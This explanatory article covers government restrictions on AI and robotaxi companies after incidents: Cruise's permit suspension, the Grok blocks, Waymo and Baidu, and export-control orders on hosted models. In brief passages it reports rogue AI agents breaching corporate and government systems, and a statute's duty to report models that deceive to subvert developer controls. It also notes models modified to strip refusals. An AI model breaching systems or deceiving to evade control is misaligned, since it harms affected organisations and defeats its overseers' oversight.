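# State restrictions on AI companies after a disaster

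## What governments can restrict after an AI disaster

State restrictions on AI companies are legal limits that a government places on a particular developer or operator of artificial intelligence (AI), usually because one of its systems has done harm or come close to it. They range from a duty to report to a regulator to a ban on a product. Unlike ordinary regulation, which applies to a whole industry, these restrictions apply to one company or programme, and officials often have to base them on laws written for something else, such as road traffic, telecommunications or exports. Aircraft makers and medical researchers have faced such limits for decades. AI companies began to face them in the 2020s, for instance when California suspended the driverless-car permits of the company Cruise after a crash.

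### Incidents and catastrophes

The events behind these restrictions vary enormously in size, and the terms for them are unsettled. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed definitions for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard". An "AI disaster" disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Governments have repeatedly acted on near misses, so "incident" here means any event in which an AI system caused harm or unauthorised access, or came close to it.

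A catastrophe is an event that causes many deaths or comparable damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), sets numerical thresholds. According to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted nearly the same thresholds for their study of AI-enabled terrorism, co-author and computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

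No AI event had caused mass deaths by December 2026, though deaths in war are hard to count because outsiders can seldom establish what part targeting software played in a particular one. In October, Harvard Gazette was still referring to the time left before a first big AI-enabled tragedy. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, a commentary from the same autumn, also acknowledges that no catastrophe had happened and lists near misses. In the most alarming one, armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship, with military planes in the air, before the military realised that it was acting on a chatbot's inaccurate output. The AI cases in the following sections are therefore incidents and near misses, which are only indirect evidence of what a government would do after a catastrophe.

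In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, without a person directing it to. The Harvard Gazette reported that during 2026, rogue agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. Many experts reserve the term "loss of control" for something much worse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A breach that the developer can end within days meets only the broader definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed meaning in the literature and proposed a scale with three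 levels. "Deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult and possibly very expensive to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

The choice of definition determines which events must be reported to an authority. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into a stranger's network and did modest damage without deceiving anyone.

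### Three degrees of restriction

The mildest restriction is supervision, where the company still makes its own decisions but must disclose them to an overseer. SB 53 imposes a light version on every large frontier developer, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Each developer must summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and give a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. After an accident, supervision can become far more intrusive. A regulator may demand tests, station inspectors on the premises, or require the company to pay for an independent monitor, an outside person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the authority.

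At the next level of restriction, the company keeps operating, but the state decides whether a model is released, which customers can have it, or who can own the company. The US government did this in June 2026, when an order under export control law took two of Anthropic's models offline. That law requires a licence before a technology can go to a foreign country or person.

A ban stops a product or programme. Most of the bans in the later sections were temporary. The suspension of Cruise's permits banned driverless operation while it lasted, and the halts that governments called in gene therapy and in research on dangerous viruses after accidents were also temporary bans.

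These degrees overlap. An order that requires a licence works as a ban if officials never grant one. A ban that ends once the company has "effective safeguards" gives the regulator a say in how the product works, since the regulator judges what is effective.

People who accept the same facts can still disagree about how far governments should restrict AI companies. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (October 2026) argues that follow-up analyses traced the year's rogue-agent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering, which known security practices can correct. If that is right, supervision is enough. Casper thinks that a serious event will come eventually and that credible risks are months, or a year or two, away. But his account of the remedies gives some support to both views. He considers the full set of safeguards for a closed model, one whose developer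 controls all access to it, quite strong when a company uses them, which suggests that a regulator could achieve a good deal just by making sure that companies use them.

### What a restriction can stop

A government can restrict four activities. It can stop research and training, so that a new model is never made. Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. The government can also block a model's release, so that the model exists but the public cannot use it. It can bar certain people, such as foreign nationals or everyone within one country's borders, from using a model that remains available to others. Finally, it can refuse to buy the model for its own agencies and forbid its contractors to use it in government work, which does not formally restrict the company's private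 business.

Banning the release of an AI model does not stop a company from training it. SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Under a ban on deployment in this sense, a company could still train the model, let its own staff use it, send it to outside testers and use it to help build a successor. The company would lose customers and revenue, and the lack of money might slow its research.

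California's legislators evidently considered internal use. Large developers must review their safeguards both before using a model extensively in-house and before deploying it, and incident reports must state whether the incident arose from internal use. These requirements give the state information about unreleased models but no power to shut them down.

The activity an order should restrict depends on where the danger arises. If outsiders misuse a chatbot, closing it to outsiders removes most of the danger. A release ban would come too late to stop an agent that breaks out of a test before release. It would also come too late for open-weight models that developers have already published for anyone to download. Casper points out that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, turns up some 15,000 versions that users have modified to remove refusals. A government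 can forbid a developer to publish its next model, but it has no practical way to recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The course of a restriction

Restrictions tend to pass through the same stages, though not always in the same order. The trigger may be a crash, a leak, a newspaper story or an admission by the company. An authority establishes what happened, and in AI cases it often depends on the company's own records. Its lawyers look for a legal power that fits. The power they find shapes much of what follows, because an official whose only usable statute concerns exports will write an order about exports, whatever the danger was. The order specifies who must stop doing what, and from when. Somebody then has to check that the company complies. The authority also sets conditions for lifting the order, sometimes at the outset and sometimes only after months of argument. The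 restrictions may end because the company has met the conditions, a court has struck down the order, or the government has changed its mind.

Engineers use a different sequence for the emergency itself. Gruetzemacher divides it into detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits the response into containing the system and then removing the threat. He argues that the order matters because relaxing containment before the threat is removed only restores the earlier situation. Regulators face a similar problem when deciding whether to lift a restriction.

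Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. Early that month, users of Musk's social network X were making Grok produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked it on 10 January and summoned X to present technical measures against further misuse. The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private operators of electronic systems, which gives officials broad authority to cut off platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator followed on 11 January and said it would restore access once effective safeguards were in place. It had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, and according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today*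 (2026) it found that X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images and failed to address risks in the tool's design. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), it did so because X confirmed that it had installed the safeguards, and access remained subject to continued monitoring. Indonesia restored access at the start of February, after X committed in writing to stronger technical safeguards and limits on certain features. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry would continuously verify X's compliance and threatened to block Grok again if officials found violations.

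In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, Trajano (2026) argues that Malaysia and Indonesia could act within days because they had the statutes ready and had blocked pornography and gambling sites before. Trajano counts this in the bans' favour, as proof that a state can deal with a clearly identifiable harm without first passing a comprehensive AI law. In Britain, the media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation first. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, reported that X could face a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying global revenue, or a court order blocking the site, depending on the outcome. Investigating first gives a company more protection against a mistaken finding, but it leaves the product running in the meantime.

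The blocks were technically weak. Trajano had warned that unilateral bans could drive users to get around them, and users did. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* described how people reached the chatbot through a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Grok's own account on X called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight". Neither order restricted the model's training or its use in other countries. X still made commitments, probably because it wanted lawful access to two large markets. A company with few customers in a country would have had less reason to give way. At least in Malaysia, the regulator also did little to check those commitments before lifting the block. It accepted the company's confirmation and left its monitoring for afterwards.

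### The choice of cases

In most of the cases that follow, a government restricted a named company or programme after harm or a near miss, or had grounds to do so and held back. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic arose from a dispute, and reviews of who may own an AI company usually start with a business deal, but both are included because a government could use the same powers after an accident. The aviation and biomedical research cases show how states behaved when people had died or laboratories had mishandled dangerous agents, a record that AI does not yet have.

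This choice excludes private lawsuits, pauses that companies impose on themselves, and voluntary promises. The excluded promises include the precautions that AI executives agreed to at the White House in the autumn of 2026, such as outside audits and broader board oversight, which The Korea Times welcomed as a useful start. Most of the cases are American and provide little evidence of what China would do. Restrictions that became public are also overrepresented. When a regulator settles a matter by telephone, there is no record to study, so open conflict probably looks more typical than it is.

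A more serious limitation is that the AI incidents were small. Contributors to Breaking Defense (2026) expect that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make abrupt and heavy-handed rules more likely, including direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and limits on the distribution of models. No government action against AI companies up to December 2026 tests that prediction. The grounding of an airliner after fatal crashes is a closer comparison, although a grounded aircraft stays where it is, while anyone who has already copied an AI model's weights can keep running the model.

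## Cruise: driverless-car permits suspended after a crash

Cruise was a San Francisco company, mostly owned by the carmaker General Motors (GM), that ran driverless taxis. California requires two permits for a commercial robotaxi service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to use public roads, either for testing or for "deployment", which includes commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers, but only to companies that already hold the relevant DMV permit. Cruise had both. The commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), dated 10 August, approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless passenger service less than eight weeks before the crash.

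### The crash and the software's error

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it started again and drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour. She survived, and SFist (2024) reported that Cruise later paid her an $8 million settlement.

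The software made its worst mistake after the car first stopped. After any collision, a Cruise car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic, depending partly on the location and apparent severity of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, failed to detect that a person was under the car, and told the car to pull over. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on a later investigation, says the car could have travelled as much as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the system mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor.

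After its cars had driven a little over five million miles, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. At 3:45 am, an engineer posted on an internal chat channel that the car had moved after the collision, and he confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman was under it at the time. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that morning. These details come from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired the day after the suspension. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the Public Utilities Commission in January 2024.

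Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a bad internet connection probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly. The city's police, firefighters and transport officials watched it that afternoon without technical trouble, noticed the dragging and asked about it. That counts against the idea that Cruise had set out to hide the footage from everyone.

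DMV officials said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again. They received the full video on 13 October, after asking for it. The Robot Report reported at the time that Cruise denied withholding anything and said it had shown officials the complete video. A forensic review inside the company could not establish which version Cruise had played.

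The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes a telephone call on 3 October in which a Cruise employee told an analyst that the car had stopped immediately on impact, but did not mention what happened next. The commission got the full video on 19 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed a fixation on press coverage. Early news reports had suggested that the Cruise car caused the accident, and the company's leaders were so intent on correcting them that they told everyone about the Nissan but said little about their own car. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no, according to Luu's notes.

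### The suspension of 24 October

Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of the state's vehicle regulations. It cites two deployment provisions because the department had found the cars unsafe for public operation and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Of the two testing provisions, one covers any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the other requires the department to suspend a permit immediately when necessary for road safety.

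Only one of these provisions is expressly about misrepresentation, but the DMV treated Cruise's silence as a safety problem too. It argued that the omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars and so put the public at risk. The argument is strong because the department's main evidence about the crash was a recording that Cruise owned.

The DMV did not need a court to suspend Cruise's permits, and the order took effect at once. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but the request would not have paused the order. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise satisfied the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV had these powers because Cruise needed its permission to operate. No American law in force by December 2026 required a similar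 permit to train or release a frontier model, so officials have no permit to suspend after an incident with such a model.

Under the DMV's order, Cruise could keep testing in California with a safety driver in the car, and the DMV had no authority over its cars in other states. But losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers without a driver. The Public Utilities Commission pointed out that it could keep its own permit suspended even if the DMV lifted its suspension, so Cruise had to satisfy both agencies.

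### Recall, fines and reporting duties

On 26 October Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. It was under no order to do so outside California, but it gave the DMV's decision as one of its reasons. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Since Cruise and GM owned all the cars, the recall amounted to a software update. The company said that with the new software, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Vogt resigned later that month, and in December Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff.

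Quinn Emanuel's report came out in January 2024, after the firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm attributed the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu thinks the conduct was normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. That may well be true, but Cruise was operating two-tonne vehicles on public streets, where its mistakes could injure people.

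The Public Utilities Commission had meanwhile ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for withholding information for 15 days and for claiming in a blog post that it had "proactively shared" the full video. The commission did not have to prove intent to deceive, because leaving out essential facts is enough to break its rules. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. In June 2024 the commission approved a penalty of $112,500, the maximum under state law according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024). The penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise also agreed to report collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024). NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* noted that the passenger permit remained suspended, with no date for its return.

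San Francisco had opposed Cruise's proposed settlement. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city argued that the reports Cruise had commissioned were inaccurate and incomplete, and that the commission should gather more evidence itself or hold the full hearing it had planned. The objection has some force, because Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies it was investigating and interviewed no regulators. SFist reported that the commission nevertheless rejected calls for an independent investigation.

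Federal officials took longer and asked for more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, requires a written report within a day of certain crashes and another after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out of both, although it had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 26 September 2024, a settlement in which Cruise accepted binding duties, included a penalty of $1.5 million. Cruise had to submit a plan for better crash reporting and then, every 90 days, tell NHTSA:

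- how many cars it had operated and how far they had driven, by zip code;
- which significant software updates it had made;
- which traffic violations its cars had committed;
- how it measured safety, and what results would lead it to expand or shrink its operations.

Company representatives also had to meet NHTSA every 90 days, with GM present. The order ran for two years, and NHTSA could extend it by up to a year. The order was much lighter than the state supervision of Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, because it did not appoint an independent monitor or restrict where the cars could drive.

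In November 2024 Cruise also settled a criminal charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to the terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years. It also accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that Cruise intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video. That finding can be consistent with the charge, which concerned the written report rather than the meetings. But the admission makes it harder to attribute the whole failure to disclose to a bad internet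 connection.

### GM's decision to stop

Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), but it never regained its driverless permits in California. On 10 December GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on personal cars. GM cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention regulators. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

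California ordered Cruise to take its driverless cars off the state's roads, and state and federal authorities imposed fines and reporting requirements. No authority ordered the pause in other states, the layoffs or the closure. Still, Cruise went more than 13 months without driverless service in its home market while competitors kept operating, which must have made the business harder to defend inside GM. It is unclear how much this mattered, because GM had good reason to present the closure to investors as careful use of capital.

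The closure also removed most of what NHTSA was supervising. GM made its announcement 75 days after the consent order. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of a separate investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The agency explained that Cruise had issued its recall and no longer had any software running on public roads. Investigators had counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries.

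### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Five years before the Cruise crash, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its tests across North America the next day. On 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, sent Uber a letter suspending its testing in the state. Arizona had used light rules to attract the industry and had no detailed permit system like California's.

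The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The board said the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

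Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber never resumed testing in Arizona, but in December 2018 it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh, with Pennsylvania's approval and two employees in each car. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora. As with Cruise, the state stopped the cars and the owner later gave up the business.

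### Suspensions in 2026

The clearest recent case is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and a day later another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV called the freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and cited similar incidents on 18 May, which had already led to a restriction and corrective actions. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May, recalled software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. The new ban will last until Waymo satisfies the DMV that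 its corrections work.

The DMV restricted Waymo much less than Cruise and acted within a week, compared with three weeks for Cruise. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Like Cruise, it went further than the order required, by also pausing commercial freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

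Chinese authorities reacted more broadly when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stalled on the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which cites unnamed sources, the authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city and froze new permits nationwide. Baidu's competitors could keep running their existing cars but not add to their fleets or enter new cities. The authorities gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, and residents began to see Baidu's cars in Wuhan again in early July. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that month that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause of the outage. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the authorities required an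 effective fix.

### Whether concealment cost more than the crash

Quinn Emanuel's phrase about a self-inflicted wound suggests that Cruise could have kept its permits by being candid. The penalties support this view up to a point. The state fine, the federal penalty and the criminal fine came to about $2.1 million, and all three were for what Cruise had said or left out, not for how the car drove. But Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times as much. Losing the permits cost more than the penalties or the payment, which are both small beside the $1 billion a year that GM expected to save.

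The evidence on this is mixed. The DMV's finding that the cars were unsafe was a separate ground for suspension, based on the dragging itself. Quinn Emanuel could not assess that ground because its assignment excluded the safety of the cars. Full disclosure on 3 October might even have led to an earlier suspension. Arizona suspended Uber's tests without accusing it of hiding anything, and California restricted Waymo after incidents in which nobody was hurt.

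Waymo's narrower ban is weak evidence that regulators reward candour, because its defect was different from Cruise's. The DMV could keep Waymo off freeways because the incidents had happened there, while Cruise's software could have misread a collision with a pedestrian on any street. Uber's return to the road after nine months is also weak evidence, since it came back with people in the cars, and Cruise did the same in under eight months.

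Cruise's concealment probably made the suspension longer. To get its permits back, Cruise had to convince officials that it had fixed the problem, largely with its own data and explanations, and those officials had already concluded that it had misled them once. The software update was ready within about a month of the crash, but more than a year later Cruise still did not have its permits.

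## Export control law and whether it reaches a running AI model

American developers do not need a permit like Cruise's to release a frontier model, so officials have no permit to suspend. Export control law is the nearest substitute, because it lets the Commerce Department tell a company overnight that it needs a licence to supply something to foreigners. The department used this power in June 2026, in the order that took two Anthropic models offline. But export law concerns things that leave the country or come into a foreigner's possession, and people who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such use.

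### How a licence requirement arises

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Part 734*, these regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere, apart from exclusions such as published software. Most covered items can go to most places without a licence.

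Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the recipient and the use. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a classification number, which determines the countries for which the exporter needs a licence. Unlisted items are classified as EAR99. A supplier generally needs a licence to send anything the regulations cover to the foreign companies and other organisations on the Entity List, even if the item would not otherwise need one. Further rules apply to particular uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence.

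BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters, and they often precede a broader public restriction. The process can be very fast, and for certain foreign-made items BIS may even give notice orally, provided an authorised official confirms it in writing within two working days.

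An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies this rule to technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but exempts object code (the version that a computer runs).

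A company that thinks a letter is unlawful has limited grounds for challenging it. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies, which leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### Chips and Chinese companies

Before 2026, export controls on AI were almost entirely controls on chips. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent letters to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. On 7 October it released a public rule covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised that rule.

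Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market, including the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By August the government had decided to allow H20 sales to China, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December the administration said it would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the United States. The official reason for the controls was to prevent military use of the chips, and the payments do nothing to prevent that.

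Members of both parties objected. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the committee voted 42–2 in January for a bill that would require licences for some chips, ban exports of more powerful ones to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences. Its sponsor, the Republican Brian Mast, compared the controls to those on foreign sales of military equipment. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post that said the bill would handicap the president in dealing with China.

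*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records Mast released in November, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach a version of Mast's bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. This version would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips one generation newer than the H200. A companion measure would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

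The Entity List restricts AI companies by name. The Commerce Department added SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, in 2019 over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It added the model developer Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Both companies continued operating, because a listing makes it hard to buy American technology but does not stop a company from training or selling models.

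Companies could also evade a listing through subsidiaries, because the restrictions applied only to listed entities. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). On 23 November 2026 the department listed Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian companies. Officials imposed all of these restrictions because they feared what a foreign government would do with the technology, not in response to an AI accident.

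### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule listed weights under entry 4E091, where the E denotes technology; a D would denote software. The distinction matters for foreign staff because showing them technology can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not.

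In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), although lawyers often describe the 2025 announcement as the rescission. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when the department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. It would have been an awkward basis for an order, since the administration had publicly condemned the whole rule as a burden on innovation.

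Weights remain within the general scope of the regulations even without their own entry, because they are items located in the United States. BIS could therefore try to restrict them by letter.

### A prompt from Toronto

Suppose a Canadian in Toronto sends a question to an AI model on a server in Virginia. The server uses the model's weights to compute a reply and sends it back across the border, but the weights and the source code stay in Virginia. If the same Canadian asks the question from a hotel in Boston, nothing leaves the United States.

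In the Toronto case, the government would have to show an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of a controlled item. In the Boston case, it would have to show a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code.

Export control rules do not fit a chatbot comfortably. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules were built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is a service that anyone can use at any time. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, or any access to the running model.

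Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect the Canadian in either city, who never receives them. It would mainly affect the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever alarmed the government and, in the long run, make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

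A developer that copied its weights to a data centre in another country might also need a licence. But sending unclassified technology abroad under end-to-end encryption is not an export if the sender meets certain security standards and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. It is unclear whether this exemption would still apply once the foreign server decrypted the weights to run the model.

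### Outputs as controlled technology

Rozenshtein's argument about outputs starts from the export regulations' definition of technology, which includes "information necessary" for the development or use of items the regulations cover, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. A reply giving a Canadian user a pasta recipe contains no such information, but a reply explaining how to build a working cyberattack tool might count as controlled technology. Because the user clearly receives the reply, the government would not have to show that using a model amounts to receiving the model itself.

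This theory covers only some replies. An answer that only repeats published information should fall outside the regulations, even if the subject is alarming. The theory also doesn't match what the Commerce Department did in June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their outputs might help to develop. A dangerous reply that the model has not yet written is at most something a user might obtain.

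To justify a complete block on these grounds, the government would have to argue that the developer's filters were too weak to keep controlled information from reaching foreigners. The two sides disagreed about that factual question in June. The theory better supports an order to fix the filters or block certain kinds of request than one that cuts off every foreign user.

It is also somewhat unclear who the exporter would be. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter when a customer uses the service to transfer technology. According to DeButts (2014), the provider does not have to monitor its servers but remains responsible for what it actually knows. An AI developer would have trouble relying on this opinion, because its own model composes the reply. The developer could also hardly claim not to know about a jailbreak that produces attack code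 once someone has shown it the jailbreak.

### Access to the running model

The broadest theory treats any use of the model as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this mainly over the meaning of "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release requires either an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it. Someone who chats with a model sees answers, not weights or code. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release (quoted in Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*).

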